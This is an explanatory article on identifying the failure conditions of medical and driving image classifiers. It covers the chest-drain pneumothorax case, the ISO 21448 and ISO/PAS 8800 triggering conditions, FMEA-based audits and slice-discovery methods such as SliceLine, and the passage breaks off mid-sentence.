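# Identifying the conditions under which deployed medical and driving classifiers fail

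## What a failure condition is and why average accuracy hides it

An image classifier assigns an image a label from a fixed list, such as "pneumothorax" (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung) or "no pneumothorax". Hospitals use classifiers to read X-rays, mammograms and photographs of skin. Cars use related programs called detectors, which also mark the position of each pedestrian or vehicle in the image. Developers train these programs on thousands of labelled examples, test them on images not used in training, and usually report one figure for the whole test set. That figure can look excellent even when the system fails most of the time on certain patients or roads. Finding the conditions under which it fails, and describing them well enough for a hospital or carmaker to act, is a separate task that draws on methods from medicine, vehicle safety engineering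 and machine learning.

### From image to decision

A classifier computes a score for each image, and someone chooses the threshold at which that score counts as a yes. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the classifier catches, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly clears. In *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, a commercial program for chest X-rays had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95% for pneumothorax when a score of 6 counted as a yes. When only a score of 10 counted, sensitivity fell to 30% and specificity rose to 99%. Raising the threshold of a pedestrian detector likewise makes the car brake for fewer shadows, but the detector misses more people.

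A classifier converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and computes its score from that. Similar images have embeddings that lie close together, but the model's measure of similarity can place images with different diagnoses close together too. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, plotted the embeddings of a skin-lesion classifier and found malignant lesions from one cancer centre, which was not represented in the training data, deep inside the cluster of benign ones. Some of these malignant lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data, and the model classified them as benign.

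This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it receives in use. A new scanner, a blurred image, or an unfamiliar variant of a disease can cause such a shift, as can nightfall for a detector trained on daytime streets.

Training data can also contain a spurious feature, which predicts the label there without being related to it in the way the task requires. For example, if one hospital treats sicker patients and prints its own marker on every film, the marker predicts disease, and ordinary training does not discourage the model from using it. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) lists hospital markers and patient positioning among the features that medical classifiers have used this way.

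### Failures and failure conditions

A failure is an output that is wrong in a way that matters for the classifier's intended use, such as a missed tumour or an undetected pedestrian. Some wrong outputs matter much less. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that missing a pedestrian directly in front of the car is more serious than missing one in a distant crowd, and that detecting the same person twice is less of a problem than detecting people where there are none.

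A failure condition is a describable property, or combination of properties, of the input or its circumstances under which the classifier's error rate is markedly higher. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, write the idea as an inequality:

$$e(S_{y,\,\text{attr}}) \gg e(S_{y,\,\neg\text{attr}})$$

Here *e* is the error rate on a set of examples *S*, *y* is the true label, and *attr* is the property in question. The label is the same on both sides, so the comparison is between diseased patients with the property and diseased patients without it. Otherwise a group could have a higher error rate merely because it contained more disease. What counts as "much greater" is a judgement. Liu and colleagues required an accuracy gap of at least 10 percentage points in their experiments.

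Failure conditions can be ordinary. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), pedestrian detectors were more likely to miss people whose lower body was hidden, who stood with their legs together, or who were seen from the side. Standing with the legs together matters for driving because people often stand that way while waiting at a crossing. A good description of a failure condition also includes the kind of error. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that architectural distortion in a mammogram, where the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, raised the risk of a missed abnormality. Dense breast tissue affected false alarms but had no significant effect on misses.

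A single error is not enough to establish a failure condition. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial program's readings of X-rays, taken with the patient lying down, against CT scans. The program missed only one large pneumothorax, a walled-off pocket of air 38 mm across. It may have missed this one because the pocket was walled off, because of the shadow around it, or for a reason nobody would think to name. The case supports at most a candidate condition, which is a suspected failure condition that nobody has yet tested on fresh data. The program's false alarms are a stronger lead, since skin folds caused 10 of the 19, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of films with skin folds that the program read correctly.

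A failure condition differs from an error slice. An error slice is a coherent group of examples on which the classifier errs unusually often, whether or not anyone can say what the examples have in common. A failure condition is a description, so it also applies to images that nobody has collected yet.

The most dangerous failures are silent, meaning that no user, monitor or confidence score (a number meant to estimate how likely a prediction is to be right) flags the wrong output. An investigation by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, concerns such failures in Tesla's camera-based driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect that its view had deteriorated or alerted the driver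 only immediately before impact.

### The arithmetic of an average

Suppose a model reads 10,000 scans and gets 400 wrong, an error rate of 4%. Now suppose 300 of the patients lay in an unusual position, and 120 of the errors were on their scans.

| | Scans | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual position | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| All other scans | 9,700 | 280 | 2.9% |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |

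The overall rate is a weighted average. If *p* is the group's share of the scans, then

$$e_{\text{all}} = p \cdot e_{\text{group}} + (1-p) \cdot e_{\text{rest}} = 0.03 \times 0.40 + 0.97 \times 0.029 \approx 0.04$$

The group's error rate is about fourteen times that of everyone else, but because the group is small, it contributes only 1.2 percentage points of the 4% overall error rate. Even if the model got all 300 of these scans wrong, its accuracy would still be 94.2%.

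In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to spot enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays. Its overall accuracy was 0.87. When they grouped the X-rays by recorded attributes such as age, sex and race, accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. When an algorithm sorted the X-rays into 15 groups of similar cases, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 and sensitivity from 0.10 to 0.98.

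In one group, with a disproportionate number of heavy men, accuracy was 0.89, slightly better than the overall figure, but the model detected only about one in ten enlarged hearts. The group was small, so the true proportion could be anywhere from almost none to a fifth. Most of these patients had normal hearts, so a model could score well by calling nearly everyone normal. Accuracy can hide a failure even within the group where the model fails, so sensitivity and specificity need to be reported separately.

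The group with the lowest accuracy, 0.61, deserves less weight. The algorithm used the classifier's own predictions to form the groups, and these X-rays are alike mainly because the model classified nearly all of them as positive. No hospital could recognise such patients before running the model. Two other groups had much the same description, X-rays showing tubes and other support devices, but their sensitivities were 24 points apart. The two groups differ in some way that nobody recorded, so the failure condition has not yet been identified.

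### The chest-drain study

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gave the problem its name in medicine. Hidden stratification means that the data contain unrecognised subsets of cases that may affect a model's training, its performance and, ultimately, patients. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several types of tumour that look and behave differently. If the test set does not record each tumour's type, nobody can see from the results that the model misses one type.

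Their best-known case used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and a copy of CheXNet, a well-known classifier. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes by eye and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition by letting the trapped air out. The team then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was visible and measured performance again.

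The main measure was the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; random guessing gives 0.5. The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 when the image showed a chest drain and 0.77 when it didn't. Positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. A pneumothorax is usually benign once treated but can kill if it isn't. A hospital that bought such a model to catch missed cases would have got an AUC of 0.77 on those cases rather than the advertised 0.87.

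This gap doesn't quite prove that the model relied on the drain. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, and small ones are harder to see, so size could account for part of the gap. A later experiment by Kina and Petersen gives stronger evidence. They trained a standard network on data in which three-quarters of the pneumothorax cases and a quarter of the other cases had a drain. The AUC was 0.995 on test images with both a drain and a pneumothorax or neither, but 0.23 on images with only one of them, which means the network usually ranked a chest with only a drain above a chest with only a pneumothorax. The test set held only 100 images, so these figures are imprecise, but small pneumothoraces alone can't easily explain an AUC so far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

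A classifier can do poorly on a subgroup for reasons other than spurious features. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip-fracture model whose overall sensitivity was 0.981, but only 0.900 on subtle fractures and 0.911 on a less common type. They attribute these lower figures to rarity and faint visual signs, and poor subgroup performance in other cases to unreliable labels. They did not consider every weak subgroup dangerous. A model for bone and joint X-rays did poorly on degenerative joint disease, but they thought this was unlikely to matter clinically because the disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

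Some later systems avoid the drain problem. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) built a system that performed comparably with and without drains. When Nakamura and colleagues tested current commercial software, 45% of the detected pneumothoraces and 42% of the missed ones had a chest drain, which is not a meaningful difference. That software fails under other conditions. It caught 97.4% of large pneumothoraces but only 44.9% of small ones, did much worse in the lower lung than in the upper, and missed more when the patient's body was rotated. New models can still rely on drains, as Kina and Petersen found in a classifier built on a medical foundation model (a large network pretrained on many kinds of images).

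### Why assurance needs conditions as well as rates

Anyone deciding whether a system is safe enough to use will want its error rate. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2022) points out that error rates can be used to rank two classifiers, but not to identify the kinds of input on which each one does badly.

That matters first because the failure condition is more common in some places than in others. If the model with the 4% error rate were used at a hospital where a fifth of the patients lie in the unusual position, its error rate would rise to 10.3% without any change in the model. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* shows the effect with CheXNet, which performed poorly on pneumothoraces without tubes and improved notably as the share of cases with tubes went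 up. Roads differ in the same way. Automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27%, according to US insurers' research reported by Carrier Management (2025), but its effect on dark roads is negligible, so the 27% is close to irrelevant for someone who walks home along an unlit road. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three cars at a mannequin at night. A Honda hit it in 84% of trials, a Mazda in 88% and a Subaru in 2%. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow down at all when the mannequin wore reflective strips, which people wear so that drivers will see them.

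Errors with a shared cause also tend to occur together, which an average error rate doesn't show. If detectors each missed 4% of people independently, a second detector would catch most of the people the first one missed, and three detectors would all miss the same person only about 6 times in 100,000. But darkness affects them all at once. In *AegisBench* (2026), an audit of detectors that search for missing people from the air, simulated low light reduced three very differently built detectors to the same very low level of performance. One detector, tested on real dusk and night photographs, found 2 of 759 people, though this was partly because the city scenes were unfamiliar. The problem is milder in clinics, but a clinic that scans ten patients in the unusual position in one day should expect four errors, while the average rate implies fewer than one.

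People can act on a condition only if they can describe it. A hospital can send every film of a rotated patient to a radiologist, but it cannot keep the model away from "the 4%". Kina and Petersen adjusted the scores separately for films with and without drains, which raised the AUC on their difficult images from 0.23 to 0.73 but lowered it on the easy ones from 0.995 to 0.73. The adjustment works only if someone, or some other program, can tell whether each new film shows a drain.

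Regulators already ask for this kind of detail. Makers of medical imaging software in the United States submit results by patient group, scanner and disease type, and *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* notes that most of this information appears in the device's labelling. Automotive safety standards call a circumstance that turns a system's limitation into hazardous behaviour a triggering condition. In July 2026 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, wrote to Tesla about the crashes in poor visibility. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects, separately for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

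## Deriving suspected conditions from the use and its hazards

A team can and should list candidate conditions before it has any of the classifier's errors to study, because errors show up only under conditions that its data covers. A test set with no night photographs will contain no errors at night, however badly the detector performs in the dark. To find such conditions, the team can start from a harm the system could cause, work out which wrong output could lead to it, and then work out which circumstances could produce that output.

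For a car, one harm is hitting a pedestrian. The detector could contribute by missing the person, by finding them too late for the car to brake, or by placing them on the pavement when they are in the road. Darkness or a parked van could cause a miss. Another harm is a rear-end collision after the detector reports a person who isn't there and the car brakes, so the team should consider posters and shop-window mannequins as possible causes. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, gives a similar example in which a detector mistakes a tree or an advertising board for a stop sign, the car brakes unnecessarily, and the car behind runs into it.

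Investigators need to describe the wrong output precisely before they look for its causes. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) points out that "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves most of the requirement open. Someone has to decide what counts as a pedestrian, how far away the detector must find one, how much of the body may be hidden, and how many consecutive frames it may get wrong before the car does something unsafe. If one missed frame is harmless, a condition that causes scattered misses matters much less than one that makes the detector lose a person for a full second.

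### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

A camera-based driving system can be dangerous even when nothing is broken, because it may fail to recognise what is in front of it. Vehicle safety standards traditionally dealt with faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. The main one, ISO 26262, is based on the assumption that a car is safe as long as everything works as intended. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise without a fault in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*.

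The standard calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. It can lie in the specification, as when the specification omits an uncommon road sign, or in technical performance, such as a sensor's limited range. A triggering condition is the circumstance that activates this weakness. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The functional insufficiency is the inaccurate perception, the hazardous behaviour is the braking, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a car. The example does not specify that condition, and an engineer would need to find it. Under the standard, a circumstance that has not yet been shown to have this effect may be called a "potential triggering condition", which corresponds to a candidate condition.

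Hazardous behaviour doesn't always end in harm, since a driver may correct it. ISO describes a highway assistant with a second camera that monitors the driver's attention. For harm to occur, one condition must send the car onto a wrong path, the driver must be inattentive, and another condition must stop the second camera from detecting the inattention. The list of suspected conditions therefore has to cover the components meant to catch the classifier's errors. Any condition that could make both the classifier and those components fail at once, perhaps low sun, belongs near the top.

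Drivers' behaviour can also be a triggering condition. Someone who switches on a highway function in a town may cause the car to ignore a stop sign. Falling asleep is different because it prevents the driver from correcting the system's error rather than causing the error.

The standard also sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. *What is SOTIF*, a guide from the engineering software company Ansys, says the priority is to discover hazardous scenarios that were previously unknown. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a manufacturer then has to show that the function behaves safely in known scenarios and that the chance of meeting further unknown, unsafe ones is low enough. Writing down "low sun on a wet road" helps with the first requirement but contributes little to the second, because a list gives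 no estimate of what its writers left out.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also called ISO/PAS 8800, extends the older standards to AI. It relies on them for hazard analysis and adds a model of how AI errors arise, a method for deriving requirements for the AI component, and a safety analysis of the datasets. Each gap that the dataset analysis finds in the training data points to a condition under which the classifier might fail.

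Hawkins works through the document for a stop-sign detector. The vehicle-level analysis sets a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Combined with the frame rate and the braking distance, this becomes a requirement to find a sign, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. Hawkins then lists the features of the road environment over which the detector must perform well:

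| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Part of sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to sign | none, minor, severe |

These six features, which Hawkins calls a simplified list, give 1,728 combinations, and one of the data requirements is to include samples of every viable combination. The dataset in the example has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign. An even spread would give about 30 images per combination, or less than one for each kind of sign. The actual spread was uneven, and the developers had too few images taken in heavy rain, so they had to add synthetic ones. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to tell the vehicle's engineers if the detector meets its requirements in only part of the range of conditions, so that another part of the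 car can compensate.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 starts too late, because it assumes someone has already translated the tolerable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the framework, nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. A team working on such a system can still list candidate conditions, but it has no agreed error rate at which a condition becomes unacceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 may change, since ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and in October registered a new project, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, the first part of a full series.

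### Burton's causal model

Burton traces an unsafe action back to limitations in the training data or the model's architecture, which cause an insufficiency in the model. Certain inputs expose the insufficiency, and the model gives a wrong output. Post-processing, such as a plausibility check or a comparison with radar, may then catch the error. Burton counts the error as a safety-related failure only if post-processing doesn't prevent it from causing an unsafe action.

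A detector trained on few pictures of people with umbrellas may depend on a visible head and shoulders. When it rains and umbrellas hide them, the detector can miss someone at a crossing, and the outcome then depends on whether the radar check picks that person up. Working through the steps in this order leads from the gap in the training data to umbrellas. A list of bad weather would not produce that candidate, because "rain" suggests drops on the lens.

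Burton states the safety requirement as a contract:

$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M_S(i))$$

For every input *i*, if the assumptions *A* about the operating domain hold, the output of the whole system *M<sub>S</sub>*, including post-processing, must satisfy the guarantee *G*. This requirement separates conditions outside the operating domain from failures within it. Dense fog violates *A* if the approved domain excludes it, and the remedy is to keep the car out of it. If the domain includes light drizzle and the detector misses people in it, *A* holds but *G* fails, so the detector has to improve or something else has to compensate.

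Nobody can check every input, so the practical test is a probability:

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\wedge G(i,M_S(i))} P(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} P(i)} \ge AC$$

*P(i)* is how likely the input is to occur in use, and *AC* is the lowest acceptable share of inputs on which the guarantee holds. Burton concedes that nobody can fully know *P* for a road, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

The model also suggests a rough way to rank candidates. If a condition accounts for a share *p* of encounters with pedestrians, the detector misses a share *e* of the people in it, and post-processing catches a share *d* of those misses, then its contribution to uncaught misses is

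$$p \times e \times (1-d)$$

Suppose heavy rain accounts for 5% of encounters with pedestrians, the detector misses 20% of the pedestrians in it, and radar catches 90% of those misses. That leaves one uncaught miss per 1,000 encounters. Suppose also that pedestrians half hidden by parked cars account for only 2% of encounters and the detector misses 20% of them too, but radar catches none of those misses because the parked cars also block it. That leaves four uncaught misses per 1,000 encounters, so the rarer condition deserves attention first.

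Burton's example analysis of a pedestrian detector shows why *d* varies so much. Plausibility checks can remove some false alarms, and other sensors can reveal some of the people the detector misses, but the analysis lists no remedy during operation for objects it detects but misclassifies. The paper doesn't test whether teams that use Burton's model find more failure conditions than teams that don't, and Burton leaves applying the model to later work.

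### Failure modes and effects analysis in medicine

Hospitals can use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method engineers have long relied on. A team goes through a process step by step, writes down how each step could fail and what would follow, and ranks the results. Adee notes in a thesis on automated driving that ISO 21448 also refers to FMEA. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to medical classifiers.

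The auditor first writes down what the classifier is for and what effect it should have on care. In the running example, a model detects hip fractures, and patients with a detected fracture are admitted under an orthopaedic team. The auditor then maps the software and the care around it, looking upstream for what makes errors more likely and downstream for how an error would affect the patient. Clinical staff can do much of this without the developer's help, since they know which patients arrive and who checks the result.

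Each risk gets scores for severity, how often it occurs, and how easily staff would detect it in time, which are combined into a risk priority number. The hip-fracture audit scored severity from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and occurrence from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). It left out the detection score because staff could not easily have noticed most of the errors, so nearly every risk would have had the same detection score.

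Liu, Glocker and colleagues warn against treating the number as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark for it. The warning is justified because, if the auditor multiplies the scores, as is usual in FMEA, a potentially fatal failure that occurs twice a year (severity 4 × frequency 1) gets the same number as a daily nuisance that injures nobody (1 × 4). The number helps the auditor decide which condition to examine first, provided someone checks the severity scores separately.

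### Two worked lists

General catalogues of failures can help fill in a blank table. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, list tilted, zoomed and noisy images among the common corruptions, and also warn of systems that nobody tested in realistic conditions. Entries from such a catalogue still have to be made specific. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, rate the hazards of driving perception by severity, exposure and whether the driver could regain control. One of their hazards is a collision after the network fails to detect objects in "unseen conditions". Nobody can collect test images for this hazard until someone names the conditions.

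The table below does this for a pedestrian detector that triggers automatic braking. The mechanisms are guesses for later tests to confirm or reject, and the exposure column needs real figures from the carmaker.

| Candidate condition | Likely mechanism | Consequence | Exposure | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlit road at night | Little contrast; few night images in training | Car doesn't brake, often at high speed | Most night driving outside towns | Track tests with a mannequin |
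| Reflective strips at night | Bright strips break up the body's outline | Same, and the wearer expects to be seen | Road workers, runners | Track tests; street images if someone labels clothing |
| Standing with legs together | Model relies on the gap between the legs | Miss just before the person steps out | Very common at crossings | Existing street images, once someone labels posture |
| Low sun ahead | Glare wipes out part of the image | Miss, possibly without a warning | Short periods, often at commuting times | Some street images; artificial glare |
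| Wheelchair user | Training labels for "pedestrian" left them out | Miss | Rare overall, common near hospitals | Probably needs staged recordings |

Exposure to pedestrians standing with their legs together should be measured as a share of encounters with pedestrians. As a share of miles driven, it would look negligible, because the total includes long highway trips with nobody on foot. This condition is a good one to test first because it is common and the images already exist.

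The second table is for a classifier that suggests a diagnosis from a photograph of the skin. A family doctor uses the classifier to decide which patients to refer to a specialist.

| Candidate condition | Likely mechanism | Consequence | Exposure | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surgical ink near a cancer | Model learned ink as a sign of cancer | Missed cancer | Nearly all patients before referral | Photographs of the same lesion before and after marking |
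| Dark skin | Few training images; different contrast | Missed or late diagnosis | Depends on the local population | Count existing images first; may need new ones |
| Small, bright, round cancer | Looks like the benign lesions in training | Missed cancer | Unknown | Images from a centre absent from training |
| Infection that resembles eczema | Similar appearance | Steroid cream, which often makes the infection worse | Common in family practice | Cases with a laboratory result |
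| Blurred or tilted phone photograph | Unlike the clinic photographs in training | Errors in either direction | High if patients take their own pictures | Cheap: photograph the same lesion several ways |

The first row comes from an example in *The medical algorithmic audit* of a model that detects surgical skin markings instead of features of the lesion. Specialists mark lesions they already suspect, so a test set from their clinics would make such a model look more accurate than it is, much as chest drains did for the pneumothorax classifier. Most of the family doctor's patients have no ink on their skin. A team that looked only at specialist images might list "ink present" as a cause of false alarms and overlook the absence of ink, which is more dangerous.

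### What such lists miss

Experts tend to list what they would find difficult themselves. Hawkins added test images with combinations that are hard for human drivers, which is reasonable but may miss what is hard for a detector. Liu, Glocker and colleagues report that 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, such as searching only part of the image or stopping after finding one abnormality. A classifier doesn't get tired of searching, so even one that is as accurate as a radiologist will probably fail on different patients.

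The hip-fracture audit supports this. Its most striking finding came from reviewing the model's errors, where abnormal bones and joints appeared disproportionately often. The auditors then labelled all such hips in the data and found an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. A radiologist might have suspected bone disease beforehand, but might equally have listed ten other conditions. Even with this result, the auditors asked for further monitoring before treating deformed hips as a confirmed failure condition. The audit paper also cautions that FMEA is incomplete and hard to reproduce, so it is worth having two groups write their lists separately and compare them.

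There can be too many combinations of factors to test them all. Twenty factors with two values each give 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing only pairs of factors requires far fewer images, because there are 760 pairs of values and a single image covers 190 of them. But one difficult case in Hawkins's example, a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, combines three factors. One image per pair also gives almost no information about an error rate. In practice the team has to choose combinations for which it can describe a mechanism of failure, and accept that it will miss others.

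Some conditions would never appear on an expert's list. Liu, Glocker and colleagues plotted brain scans from four sources and found that, before they standardised the images, the scans differed most by the site where they were taken. A classifier could use these differences as a spurious feature, like the hospital markers on X-rays. A neurologist asked which brain scans are hard to read would mention small lesions or patients who moved, but have no reason to mention the hospital.

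## Finding groups of errors in existing data

A team with a labelled test set and the classifier's predictions on it can examine the errors to find the conditions under which the classifier fails. The hip-fracture auditors did this by eye, reading through the model's mistakes and noticing the deformed bones. Slice discovery automates the search with a program that takes the labelled examples and predictions and returns groups with a high error rate. A person or a second program then describes what the examples in each group have in common.

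A group made up of all of a classifier's errors has an error rate of 100%, but it doesn't show under which conditions the classifier fails. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) therefore also requires a group to be coherent, meaning that its members share something an expert in the field would recognise. The methods differ mainly in how they ensure coherence. Some only consider groups that share a recorded attribute, and others group images that a model represents as similar.

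Either way, the result is an error slice with a suggested description, and that description is at most a candidate condition for failure. Searching for misses only among diseased patients helps, because every case then has the same true label.

### Searching recorded attributes

If each image comes with a record of the view, the scanner and the patient's age and sex, a program can try combinations of these. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built SliceFinder to do this for data in tables. It compares each slice *S* with all the remaining examples *S′* and computes an effect size:

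$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\times\frac{\psi(S)-\psi(S')}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

Here *ψ* is the average loss, which grows as the model becomes more confident in wrong answers, and *σ*² is the variance of the loss. An effect size of 1 means the two groups' average losses differ by one standard deviation. SliceFinder reports a slice only if the effect is large enough and statistically significant.

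Effect size compares a group's loss with the loss on the remaining examples, so it can rank groups differently from average loss alone. In one example, a model predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Its average loss is lower for men (0.41) than for people in professional occupations (0.45), but the effect size is larger for men (0.28 against 0.18). The loss is only 0.22 for women and about 0.33 for people outside professional occupations, so the loss for professionals is closer to the loss for everyone else.

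SliceFinder tries single attributes first, then pairs, then larger combinations. Once a slice passes both tests, the program stops refining it, because narrower slices contain fewer examples and are harder to describe. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) argues that this rule can hide the slices with the largest errors. Suppose a chest X-ray model has an error rate of 8% on rotated patients, and 40% on rotated patients whose films came from a bedside machine. SliceFinder could report "rotated" and never test the combination with the higher error rate.

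Their own method, SliceLine, gives every slice a score and finds the slices with the highest scores:

$$sc = \alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e}-1\right)-(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|}-1\right)$$

The first bracket rewards a slice whose average error is high compared with that of the whole dataset. The second penalises a slice that contains few of the *n* examples. The user chooses the weight *α*, and a slice must score above zero to appear in the results.

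The choice of *α* can decide whether the search finds anything. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, the model got 40% wrong for the 300 patients in an unusual position, against 4% overall. The error rate for this slice is 10 times the overall rate, and the full dataset is 33.3 times the size of the slice. With *α* at 0.5, the default in the published algorithm, the score is −11.7 and SliceLine discards the slice. With *α* at 0.95, which Sagadeeva and Boehm used in their speed tests, the score is 6.9. SliceLine would miss this slice at any *α* below about 0.78.

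SliceLine also ignores slices with fewer than 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. The usual reason, given in *FreaAI* (2021), is that small slices are more likely to be artefacts. In its example, the model's accuracy was 0.688 on a slice of 122 people and 0.797 on a slice of 8,538, but the evidence that it underperformed was much stronger for the larger slice. This reasoning suits a company that wants to raise overall accuracy. For a condition that could kill someone, a team should lower the limit and accept more false leads, because a 1% rule discards every rarer condition, however serious.

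The size rule makes the search fast. A slice defined by two attributes cannot contain more examples than either attribute alone. If one scanner took only 60 of 10,000 films, no combination that includes this scanner can reach the minimum of 100, so SliceLine skips them all. In a dataset of advertising clicks, only 209 of 75,573,541 attribute values met the size rule. Narrowing a slice also cannot increase its total error. SliceLine can therefore calculate the highest score that any narrower slice could reach, and skip all of them if this score is below zero or too low for the current list of worst slices. It skips only combinations that could not have made the list, so the result is the same as checking every one. *HiBug2* (2025) similarly limits its search by setting a minimum number of examples and a maximum number of combined attributes.

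These methods can't find a group of errors if nobody recorded the attribute that defines it. SliceFinder and SliceLine would both have missed the problem with chest drains, because the public X-ray collection had no column for drains.

### Tagging images in words

A second model can fill in missing attributes. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a large language model to label examples against any criterion the user writes. This suits a team that has a list of suspected conditions but no records to check them against.

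In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) do something similar for pedestrians. They start from attributes that safety experts might use to describe the operating domain, such as age, clothing colour and how much of the person is hidden. They cut each pedestrian out of the street image and use CLIP to tag the cut-out with these attributes. CLIP is a model trained on pairs of images and captions to give a picture and a matching phrase similar embeddings. Then they run SliceLine on the tags and the detector's errors.

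CLIP makes mistakes. On images taken from trains, only about 42% of the people it tagged as young were young. Such mistakes make a real weakness look smaller, because the tagged group contains people who don't have the attribute. If *S* means that a person has the attribute and *C* that CLIP tagged them with it, the true error rate can be estimated as

$$p(e\mid S)=\frac{p(e\mid C)\,q-p(e\mid\neg C)\,(1-p)}{p+q-1}$$

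where *p* is the share of tagged people who have the attribute and *q* is the share of untagged people who don't. The researchers estimated these shares by checking 60 images per attribute by hand.

Suppose a detector misses 40% of people with umbrellas and 5% of everyone else. If 60% of the "umbrella" tags and 95% of the "no umbrella" tags are right, the detector appears to miss only 26% of people with umbrellas. The formula corrects this to 40%. But this assumes that the detector misses people with umbrellas equally often whether or not CLIP detected the umbrella. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this assumption doesn't always hold. For example, both models can fail on a dark, blurred figure.

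The test used 202,599 celebrity portraits that people had already tagged. A classifier that should have answered "person" often answered "artifact" when the person wore a hat. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69%. The estimate from CLIP's tags alone was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. For people in hats without beards, the corrected estimate was 69%, but the true rate was 51%. The method found the right condition, but its corrected rates are too inaccurate to use in a safety case.

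The results on street images need the same caution. One detector missed an estimated 22% of pedestrians in its worst slice, compared with 6% on average, and its weak slices often involved hidden bodies, skin colour and clothing colour. A model tested on the images from trains missed an estimated 100% of pedestrians in its worst slice, and its main weakness concerned age. CLIP's "young" tag was wrong more often than right on those images, so someone should check the ages by hand before acting on the age result.

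### Single objects in driving scenes

A detector may miss one of twelve pedestrians in a street image. A method that marks the whole image as a failure mixes the missed pedestrian's features with those of the other eleven. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead treats each object and each false detection as a separate example.

Some methods describe groups of errors with sentences instead of tags. The tags "bicycle" and "occluded" don't express that a person is standing in front of the bicycle, and no simple combination of tags describes a dumpster that looks like a truck. In GH-ESD, a language model lists reasons why the task might be hard. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then describes regions of the actual images, and the language model uses features that recur in these descriptions to propose more reasons.

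The program then asks the vision-language model whether each marked object fits each hypothesis. It converts the model's raw scores *z* for the words "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1:

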